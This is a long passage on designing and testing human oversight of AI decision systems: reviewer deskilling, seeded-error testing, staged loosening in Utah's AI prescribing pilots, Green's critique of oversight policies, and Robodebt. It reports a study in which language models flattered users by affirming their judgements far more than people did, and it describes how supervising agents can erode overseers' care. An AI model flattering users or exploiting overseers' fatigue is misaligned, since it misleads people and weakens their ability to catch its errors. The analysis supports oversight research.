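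Reviewers should also practise on the system's actual mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered errors in training became better at spotting them later. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, a random set of forty contains only about two errors, so trainers have to add more. They should tell reviewers about the added errors and include correct outputs that look suspicious. Otherwise reviewers may come to expect far more errors than the system makes and start overriding correct outputs.

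### Doctors who found less without AI

A well-chosen reviewer may still lose skill by working with AI every day. The most widely discussed evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it.

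The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). AI's introduction was still associated with lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred.

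The study's main weakness is that it had no comparable group of doctors who carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have missed more. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the later period, which was below the earlier rate. If they had lost only their ability to work unaided, the AI should have made up for it. Either they searched less carefully in every examination, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

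Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marker, and they could drop that habit much faster than they could regain a lost skill. A stronger study would introduce AI to randomly chosen doctors at different times and keep measuring their work after the AI was taken away. It is also unclear how far a finding about spotting shapes on a moving image applies to reading benefit files. The study is a good reason to monitor how reviewers perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they will lose.

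### When oversight wears down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. The paper starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

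Agents make this worse, in their view, because the user mainly sees a stream of requests for approval. Answering them requires less searching for evidence and less weighing of alternatives than doing the task. Users get tired of approving and fall back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If developers train the system on users' approvals, hasty approvals reward plans that are easy to skim, which encourages more hasty approvals.

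Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the task is still running, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good argument that supervising agents is harder than searching the web, but it doesn't show that supervisors' skills decline. Their position paper contains no new experiments, and its evidence on agents includes a blog post and an anonymous Reddit comment. The training loop they propose is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it in a deployed system.

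The worry that relying on AI erodes reviewers' skills is most convincing for newcomers. An experienced caseworker who stops assembling files may slowly forget how, but a new one who has only ever reviewed the software's flags has never learned, and will have little to draw on when the software is wrong. New reviewers should therefore decide cases unaided before they start checking the AI's work.

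Mitchell and colleagues recommend that everyone else regularly work without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted tasks, and take enforced breaks. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly encouraged airlines in 2013 to have their pilots fly by hand more often. If each of the 14 reviewers in the benefits agency worked unaided for one day a month, or about one working day in twenty, this would take up 0.7 of a full-time post. Reviewers get some practice every day when they record a first opinion before seeing a flag, but this doesn't include the later work of resolving discrepancies and writing a decision.

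Reviewers need feedback when they practice without the AI, or they may only repeat their mistakes. Closed cases are useful for this because the agency can compare each answer with what an appeal or a full investigation established. They are also safer than live cases where the AI is clearly better than people, since a patient should not get a worse examination so that a doctor can maintain her skills. Unaided practice will not help a reviewer whose quota forces her to approve everything. Nobody has yet established how much unaided practice people need.

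### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it.

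The aftermath of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits the description. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal investigators also blamed her inattention, but they criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures, poor supervision of its drivers and failing to guard against complacency. The driver could have braked, but Uber had given her a job in which attention predictably lapses and had cut the number of people in the car from two to one.

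A benefits caseworker who signs two hundred suspensions in a morning is in a weaker position than the driver. If one of them leads to an eviction, her name will be on the decision, while the manager who set the workload may not appear in the file. Yet people in such roles may not feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had one. A reviewer without a meaningful choice may therefore take less care over decisions that others will hold her accountable for.

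According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they had causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By this standard, a reviewer who could not open the original file was not responsible for an error that only the file revealed. Legal liability can follow different rules. Several parties can be responsible for the same harm, so blaming the agency does not automatically excuse a reviewer who ignored a letter on her screen.

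| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its testing, the instructions and the controls | Weaknesses it knew of and did not disclose, misleading scores, an override that does not work |
| Deployer | The use, staffing, targets and training | An unsuitable use, an impossible workload, pressure to agree |
| Reviewer | Judgement in the individual case | Ignoring evidence that she had the time and means to check, or failing to report a problem she noticed |

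Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work further. An operator might watch single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers analyse the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors communication between operators and developers. They stress that an organisation has to assign these tasks explicitly. Otherwise, a reviewer may notice that the software keeps flagging farm workers and assume that the developers already know, while the developers take the lack of complaints as a sign that the system works well. The deployer should therefore name who receives such reports and who can suspend the system, though one person may do both.

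### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that even a careful list of duties can miss something, because people develop expertise by dealing with one another rather than each having a fixed amount of it. She concludes that the quality of oversight depends on the relationships among the professionals who use an AI system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people affected.

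The Polish job centres offer some support for this. They all used the same software under the same law, yet AlgorithmWatch found that its role varied with each office's culture. In many offices the computer effectively decided, while in others its profile was one part of a broader assessment. Relationships can also make oversight worse, since colleagues can teach one another that nobody overrides the software.

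Banks worries that AI will replace useful conversations. A caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about an odd bank statement may accept a precise-looking score instead. She also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. That finding concerns chatbots, so it is more relevant to an assistant that discusses a case with the reviewer and praises her reasoning than to a bare risk score. Reviewers could protect conversations with colleagues by meeting weekly to discuss cases on which two of them disagreed.

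Developers also need contact with reviewers. Banks describes professionals who help to select and correct data, monitor models and explain how the work is really done. In a benefits agency, a reviewer could show developers what a seasonal worker's file looks like and learn from them which of its documents the software never reads.

Claimants are the hardest group to include because most of them never meet the reviewer. The phone call before a suspension gives them one chance to be heard. The agency should also send appeal results to the reviewer who made the decision, not only to the legal department. If a tribunal restores a farm worker's benefit because his employer paid three months' wages at once, the reviewer will know what to ask the next claimant with a similar payment.

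## Testing oversight and deciding when to loosen it

An agency can choose its reviewers well, train them and protect them from pressure, and still not know how many of the software's errors they catch. It cannot find this out from a written procedure. Cigna could have described its batch denials as review by a licensed doctor with authority to pay the claim, and an auditor who read only that description would have found little wrong with it.

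Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. People can do this by taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, or, most ambitiously, working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An agency that relies on its reviewers to catch errors has to measure how many they catch.

### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies with the AI Act's article on human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the organisation has told its reviewers about automation bias, trained them in the system's limitations and given them a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while someone measures whether they notice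 wrong outputs and override them correctly.

A checklist takes little effort and will quickly reveal that a stop button is missing. But an organisation can tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. An auditor could also keep adding ever finer items about reviewers' skills or the length of their shifts. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards. An agency can guard against this by writing down the catch rate it will accept before it starts testing.

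Testing oversight takes time and people who know how to run experiments, and a result from a hospital may not apply to a welfare office. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests. Some duties have no agreed right answer to test against. For example, an official may treat applicants fairly by one definition and unfairly by another, and no reviewer can satisfy every definition at once.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. For high-stakes decisions, this relies too heavily on the checklist, because even a clear result can give no information about how many errors reviewers catch. It would be better to use the checklist to confirm that reviewers can correct an error, and then always test whether they do.

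### Why an override rate misleads

Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the software, but this rate doesn't measure how many of the AI's errors they catch. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 cases, in which the AI has made 50 errors. If one overrides only the 50 errors and the other overrides 50 correct outputs, both have an override rate of 5%, although the first caught every error and the second caught none.

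| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed, out of 950 | 38 | 18 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Errors left | 58 | 18 |

Both reviewers override 68 outputs, but A leaves more than three times as many errors as B. A also leaves more errors than the 50 the AI made alone, so her reviews fail the break-even condition. B's result is the best possible with 68 overrides. Overriding 68 cases at random would leave about 111 errors.

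An override rate cannot show that oversight works, but a very low one can show that reviewers are missing errors if the agency knows roughly how many the AI makes. If the AI makes about 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who overrides only five of those outputs cannot have caught more than five of the errors. A sudden change in the rate is also a good reason to look at some cases.

### Ability and readiness to override

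An override rate reflects both a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and her general readiness to override. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to the oversight of AI in a 2024 paper.

Imagine that each case makes a reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that she overrides the AI when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs usually make her more suspicious than correct ones, but not always. If she lowers her threshold, she will catch more errors but also override more correct outputs. To catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs, she has to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

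The usual measure of ability is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *h* is the catch rate, *f* is the false override rate, and *z* converts each percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Reviewer A's catch rate of 60% converts to 0.25 and her false override rate of 4% converts to −1.75, so her *d′* is 2.0. A reviewer who overrides at random has a *d′* of zero, however often she overrides.

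The next table shows what would happen if A kept the same ability but changed her threshold.

| A's readiness to override | Errors caught, out of 50 | Correct outputs wrongly changed, out of 950 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 19 | 10 | 41 |
| As now | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Higher | 38 | 95 | 107 |

If A overrode the AI less often, she would improve the results instead of making them worse, even though she would be no better at spotting errors. But she would also let 31 of the AI's errors through instead of 20. If those errors are mostly wrongful refusals, and much more harmful than the mistakes she avoids, the agency may prefer her present threshold.

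The distinction helps an agency choose a remedy. Blame, quotas and general warnings about automation bias mostly affect readiness. Access to the original file, more time and practice on the system's typical mistakes are more likely to improve ability. If a training course raises the catch rate from 60% to 76% but also raises the false override rate from 4% to 10%, the reviewers have only moved their threshold, as in the last row of the table. An agency that measured only the catch rate would wrongly conclude that the course had improved their ability.

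### Planting known errors

An agency can calculate a catch rate only if it knows which outputs were wrong. Successful appeals reveal only the errors that somebody contested. The alternative is to place seeded errors, which are outputs known to be wrong, among real cases.

In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) similarly proposes that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In one example, the system suggests an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice this and enter the correct range. AESIA wants deployers to use the mode before launch and in training, but only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one.

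That is a serious concern, but reviewers who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon. An agency can start with AESIA's method and then put seeded cases in the ordinary queue, provided that no decision on them can take effect. For the benefits fraud flags described earlier, the procedure could look like this:

1. Collect errors that the system has really made, from appeals, complaints and earlier checks. Include flags that it should have raised but didn't, as well as wrong ones.
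2. Ask two experienced caseworkers to decide each case separately from the full file. Leave out any case on which they disagree.
3. Build the test case from a closed file, changing names and other identifying details consistently in every document. Never alter the output on a live claim.
4. Tell reviewers that some cases are tests, but not which ones or when they will arrive. Spread them over the day and the week.
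5. Block any payment change, letter or database entry that the decision would normally trigger. If the reviewer phones the claimant, a colleague with a script should answer.
6. Add cases in which the software is known to be right, including some that look suspicious, to measure the false override rate.
7. Tell the reviewer the result soon after she decides, and keep test cases out of the agency's ordinary statistics.

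Invented errors are a poor substitute for those in the first step. Errors invented at headquarters will probably be ones that people there find easy to imagine. Reviewers might catch every absurd income figure but still miss a payment that a bank posted twice.

The agency should score the results by type of error and by the group of claimants affected. A team may catch 90% of misread payslips but only half of the errors in translated documents, and an overall figure would hide this. For judgements with no agreed right answer, the agency can give different reviewers the same file with only the claimant's name or nationality changed. If they treat the two versions differently on average, there is a problem with the review.

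Scores from seeded errors are better evidence about the job than about individual reviewers. If managers use the scores to punish reviewers, they will start looking for the tests and overriding any AI output that looks odd. This raises the measured catch rate but harms claimants whose cases the AI had got right.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have planted errors of this kind for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, a message tells her it was artificial. The software also tells her if she misses one. The airport learns what share of artificial threats its screeners detect, and the screeners practice spotting objects they may never encounter in a real bag.

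The method suits luggage particularly well because each bag takes seconds to check and an extra picture does not affect the passenger. A benefits file takes 12 minutes and contains documents that have to agree with one another, so a convincing fake takes more work to make. Screeners can also learn to recognise the artificial pictures by small flaws, and caseworkers could learn to recognise test files if the names all came from the same short list.

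Screening also offers the best-known evidence that people miss more of what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In later experiments with simulated luggage, the team found that rarity mainly made people less ready to report a target, so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms.

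This shift makes some sense, because most suspicions turn out to be wrong when targets are rare. It becomes dangerous when a miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. A reviewer who handles 30 cases a day will encounter, on average, one or two errors a day if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, but only about one every three days if it is wrong in 1%. A software upgrade that makes errors rarer can therefore lower the share of errors the reviewer catches.

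Seeded errors partly counteract this by making errors more common, but they can also raise the catch rate being measured. If an agency adds one seeded error to every hundred cases of a system that is wrong 1% of the time, reviewers see twice as many errors. They may then catch a larger share of errors than they would without the tests, so the agency should not assume that the rate will last if it stops seeding. The size of the effect may also not carry over from visual searches that take seconds to reading files.

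### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 seeded errors, or 80%. With a different 60, they might have done better or worse by luck. The 95% confidence interval, using Wilson's method, runs from about 68% to 88%. An agency that requires a catch rate of at least 75% cannot conclude from this test that its reviewers meet the standard.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
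|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 80% | 68–88% |
| 240 | 192 | 80% | 74–85% |
| 15 in translated files | 9 | 60% | 36–80% |
| 45 in other files | 39 | 87% | 74–94% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many errors. The last two rows divide the original 60 errors by type. The result for translated files is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion, but it is a good reason to plant more errors in those files.

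These intervals assume that errors are independent. If one exhausted reviewer made 10 of the 12 misses, the result reflects her fatigue more than the team's performance, and the intervals are too narrow.

An agency that handles 400 cases a day and seeds one error per hundred cases would plant four a day and reach 60 in three working weeks. The extra reviews would take less than an hour of staff time a day, plus the work of preparing the files. A single reviewer handling 30 cases a day would need 200 working days to see 60 seeded errors, so the agency can measure the team every month but should be slow to draw conclusions about individuals.

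Comparing two designs takes longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, the agency would need roughly 300 seeded errors with each version of the screen, or 600 in total. At four a day, that would take 150 working days. Langer and colleagues are right that such testing is expensive, and a small agency would do better to pool its results with those of other agencies that use the same system.

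### Utah's acne pilot

A team that has measured the system and its reviewers may find that a person no longer needs to approve every case. The team can then loosen oversight in stages. People first approve every output before it takes effect, then review outputs afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and does not treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The company described three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes:

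| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

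Accounts differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes approval by one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The difference matters most in the second stage, where a patient could use the wrong cream for a week before a physician reviews the case. That delay may be tolerable, but a week without income because a benefit payment was wrongly stopped is harder to accept, so an agency should not copy the weekly interval.

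To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions are public and were set before the results, so a bad outcome is harder to rationalise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also provides for state-vetted outside auditors to validate the statistics. It forbids the company to use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and states that the permission is not an endorsement.

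Utah's earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has similar stages but vaguer tests. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% of renewals each month. The company's proposal names agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) stresses that the state can change or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks, but it is hard to tell when the system has missed them without a pass mark.

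Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged loosening makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, considers the reviews of the first 1,250 patients in the renewal pilot meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Continuous review is not always safer, since a physician who approves hundreds of correct prescriptions may stop reading them or change some for the worse. But this risk is a reason to loosen review only if the early stages provide strong evidence, and the number of patients in those stages limits how strong that evidence can be.

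### What agreement with physicians can show

Agreement has the same weakness as an override rate, because physicians who approve almost everything will also reach 95%. Two independent physicians are a better safeguard than one, but the AI's choice can influence both if they see it first. Adding some known wrong prescriptions to the first stage, where a physician must approve each prescription before the patient receives it, would show how often physicians notice a bad one.

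Disagreement does not prove that the AI was wrong either. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians in the renewal pilot agreed with 91% of the AI's decisions, and that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. So the second physicians seem to have sided with the AI in about two thirds of the cases where the first physicians disagreed with it. But if they saw only the disputed cases, agreement could not have fallen, and nobody would have looked for errors that the AI and the first physician shared. A fair check would also have a second physician review some undisputed cases without seeing the AI's or the first physician's answer.

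The severity of disagreements also matters, because a system with ten trivial disagreements in a hundred may be safer than one with a single dangerous error. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had graded the disagreements in the renewal pilot by medical risk, and that none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These grades are more useful than a bare percentage, although the company assigned them itself.

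A hundred patients is also a small sample. If physicians agree in exactly 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate is 89% to 98%. A system with a true agreement rate of only 90% would have about a 6% chance of passing.

### What a clean record can rule out

A system with a true serious error rate of 3% would still have no serious errors in 100 cases about one time in twenty. The chance that one case is free of serious error is 97%, and 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper 95% limit on the true rate after *n* cases without an event as about 3 divided by *n*.

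| Cases with no serious error | Highest true rate still plausible | Serious errors that rate would cause in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, even close to zero. But an organisation that loosens review after 500 clean cases has to accept that there could be 60 serious errors in the next 10,000. Before it starts, it should decide what error rate it can tolerate and work out how many clean cases it needs. If it can tolerate no more than one serious error in 1,000 cases, it needs about 3,000 clean ones, even if that delays the launch.

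The rule also assumes that someone notices every serious error. If half go unnoticed, perhaps because patients stop using the app and never report a reaction, the limits double to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

In Utah, physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, so an absence of serious harm is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. To learn what would have happened without the physicians, the state needs to count the dangerous prescriptions they stopped. If the 500 patients in the second stage include the first 100, only 400 will have received a prescription without prior approval, and the limit for the AI alone is about 0.75%.

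An overall record can also hide how little evidence there is about particular groups. Suppose only 25 of 500 patients have dark skin, on which inflammation can look different in a photograph. Even if none of the 25 suffers a serious error, the true rate of serious errors in that group could be as high as 11%. The organisation could keep requiring prior approval for these patients until it has seen more of them, while loosening the requirement for others.

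Sampling in the final stage finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks a random 10%. The sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. If the physician recognises only 80% of the errors she sees, the chance of finding at least one falls to 34%. Reviewing every case with a reported side effect should help, but cannot reveal a mistake that the patient hasn't noticed. An organisation can add a second sample of cases that look risky, as long as it keeps the random one for estimating the error rate.

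### When to tighten review again

Evidence from a pilot applies to the system, patients and reviewers it covered. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply. AESIA asks for special attention whenever a new version of the model or its data goes live. The organisation should therefore write rules for tightening review at the same time as the rules for loosening it.

| Trigger | Response |
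|---|---|
| The provider updates the model, its instructions or its data | Run the new version on stored cases, have people review every changed output, and restore full review until a fresh set of live cases is clean |
| A new group of people, a new language or a new region | Approve every case in that group before it takes effect |
| A new type of decision, such as prescribing tablets as well as creams | Start again at the first stage |
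| One serious error | Restore prior approval for similar cases and look for others |
| More disagreements in the random sample than the agreed limit | Review every case until somebody finds the cause |
| A fall in the catch rate for seeded errors | Check workload, training and the screen, and do not rely on later samples until the rate recovers |
| New reviewers or a much higher caseload | Repeat the seeded-error test |

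The first trigger depends on the provider telling its customers about updates, which the contract should require. Running the new version on stored cases reduces the number physicians have to review. If the answer changes in 20 of 500 cases, they can review those 20 and some of the unchanged answers, since both versions can make the same mistake. Stored cases don't help with patients unlike any in the pilot, so a new population needs full review even when the software stays the same.

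The agreed limit on disagreements should allow for chance. Suppose physicians check 100 of the AI's decisions a month and normally disagree with 4% of them. If the organisation tightens review whenever they disagree with nine or more, it will do so unnecessarily in about 2% of months. If the true rate rises to 10%, the organisation will have about a two in three chance of noticing within the first month. A limit of six would catch the problem sooner but cause many more false alarms, and after several of those, staff may begin to ignore them.

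A single serious error is enough reason to tighten review, without waiting for a statistical threshold. One such error in 500 cases puts the upper 95% limit on the true rate at about 0.95%, compared with 0.6% if there were none. Tightening review is also a small burden compared with the harm it may prevent, provided the organisation still has people who can do it. Utah's second stage needs physicians to review every case, and its third needs them for about one in ten. A company that let the other physicians go could not return to full review immediately if an update went wrong, so it should keep enough of them on call for as long as the AI prescribes.

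## Controls beyond the individual reviewer

A reviewer sees one case at a time, in a system that somebody else chose. Reviewing cases carefully will not fix a system that applies an unlawful rule or that the agency should never have bought. Catching these faults requires controls on the agency itself.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance and papers on American risk scores for defendants and child welfare. He found three approaches to human oversight and objected to each.

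| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | A token reviewer takes the decision outside the rule |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document sets a standard for "meaningful", and explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs |

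Green doubts reviewers mainly because agencies give them a harder job than they had before. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. Green cites research in which London police officers checking matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were.

Green also finds a contradiction in what the policies require. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

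Green's claim that the "vast majority" of research shows people cannot oversee algorithms reliably is too strong for the current evidence. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge's decisions were better than the score's recommendations. Green himself mentions a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors. The evidence does support the narrower claim that nobody should assume a reviewer helps until someone has measured the effect.

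He also argues that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. A legislature that distrusts a tool can approve it by adding a human reviewer, when it should demand a better tool or none. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that assesses job seekers, but answered critics by saying it was only a "second opinion" for staff to check. When a system fails, the agency using it can also blame the reviewer.

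Green adds that even excellent reviewers would have this effect, because they would make an unjust system harder to oppose. That argument is too broad, because it would count against any improvement to a bad system, including one that would soon prevent a wrongful arrest.

### Evidence first, then public approval

Green would replace reliance on reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would write a report justifying its use. In the report, the agency would first check that the use should not be banned. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how far tests on the actual task show that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

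| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides all or most of it | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that they do so well. Green suggests cheap laboratory experiments with lay people first, then experiments with the officials who will use the tool, and finally monitoring after launch. Before suspending any payments, the benefits agency with the fraud flags would have to show how many wrong flags its reviewers catch.

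In the second stage, the agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does this for surveillance technology. City departments must report on its uses and effects, discuss the report at a public meeting and get the council's approval. For national agencies, Green points to the US process for making regulations, where an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and must respond to them.

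Testing reviewers costs money and can take months, and a small town has nobody to do it. Meanwhile, claimants would go without a tool that might have helped them. Green limits the procedure to high-stakes uses, and small agencies could share the cost. Correcting mistakes afterwards may also cost more than some delay, as it did in Australia.

Councillors may also be unable to judge a validation study, which would make their approval another formality. An independent auditor could check the statistics and leave the council to decide the questions it is competent to answer, such as how many wrongful suspensions are tolerable.

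Politics is a more serious obstacle. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the political and financial pressures behind a large savings measure make governments unlikely to announce or pilot it in advance. Voters might also approve a scheme that harms an unpopular minority. The evidence stage should therefore be a legal condition that a popular vote cannot waive.

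Finally, no committee can know that a claimant's September income came from three weeks of harvest work. Green accepts this, and his scheme gives people a larger role the more a decision depends on individual circumstances. He argues that a reviewer's presence should not be what makes the system permissible, but he does not want agencies to remove reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

### Robodebt

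From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, a simple automated scheme with no machine learning, to recover what it believed were overpaid benefits. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later described a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

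The central rule was income averaging. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, so the software spread the income evenly across each period. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in ten fortnights of work, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other sixteen. Averaged over the year, the software would count A$500 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, she would get a bill for A$3,200 that she didn't owe.

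Staff had investigated such discrepancies under the earlier process, but the online system that began in July 2016 automated much of that work. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023). The people who received the letters had to prove the debts wrong.

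A human in the loop would not necessarily have prevented the harm. Staff were more involved in later phases, according to the news site BTW Media, and figures in the Australian Government's response to the royal commission show that about four fifths of the 1.15 million reviews came after the first online phase. A caseworker who checked the woman's bill would have found the arithmetic correct. Only someone who questioned averaging itself could have found the error, and a caseworker had no power to abolish the rule.

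The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney. Some went without food and some died by suicide, SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. The department was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people, but the markers on their files often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

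There were plenty of warnings, including heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and about 210 tribunal rulings against the scheme. The government appealed none of these rulings. Carney reports the royal commission's finding that the department avoided appeals because an appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a decision that the department had to apply to everyone. Officials also delayed or refused the formal decisions that people needed before they could go to the tribunal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had doubts about the scheme's legality but left them out of published reports.

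The Federal Court ended the scheme in November 2019, when it ruled that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The government later reduced all such debts to zero. Carney points out that the scheme ended only on legal grounds. He doubts that a lawful scheme with an equally bad calculation would have ended before a change of government.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefit system, tens of thousands of families were harmed even though officials took part throughout. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to show afterwards what they had paid for childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check, and for part of that time one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applications with high scores went to an official who, according to Amnesty International's 2021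 investigation, was given no information about the reason for the score.

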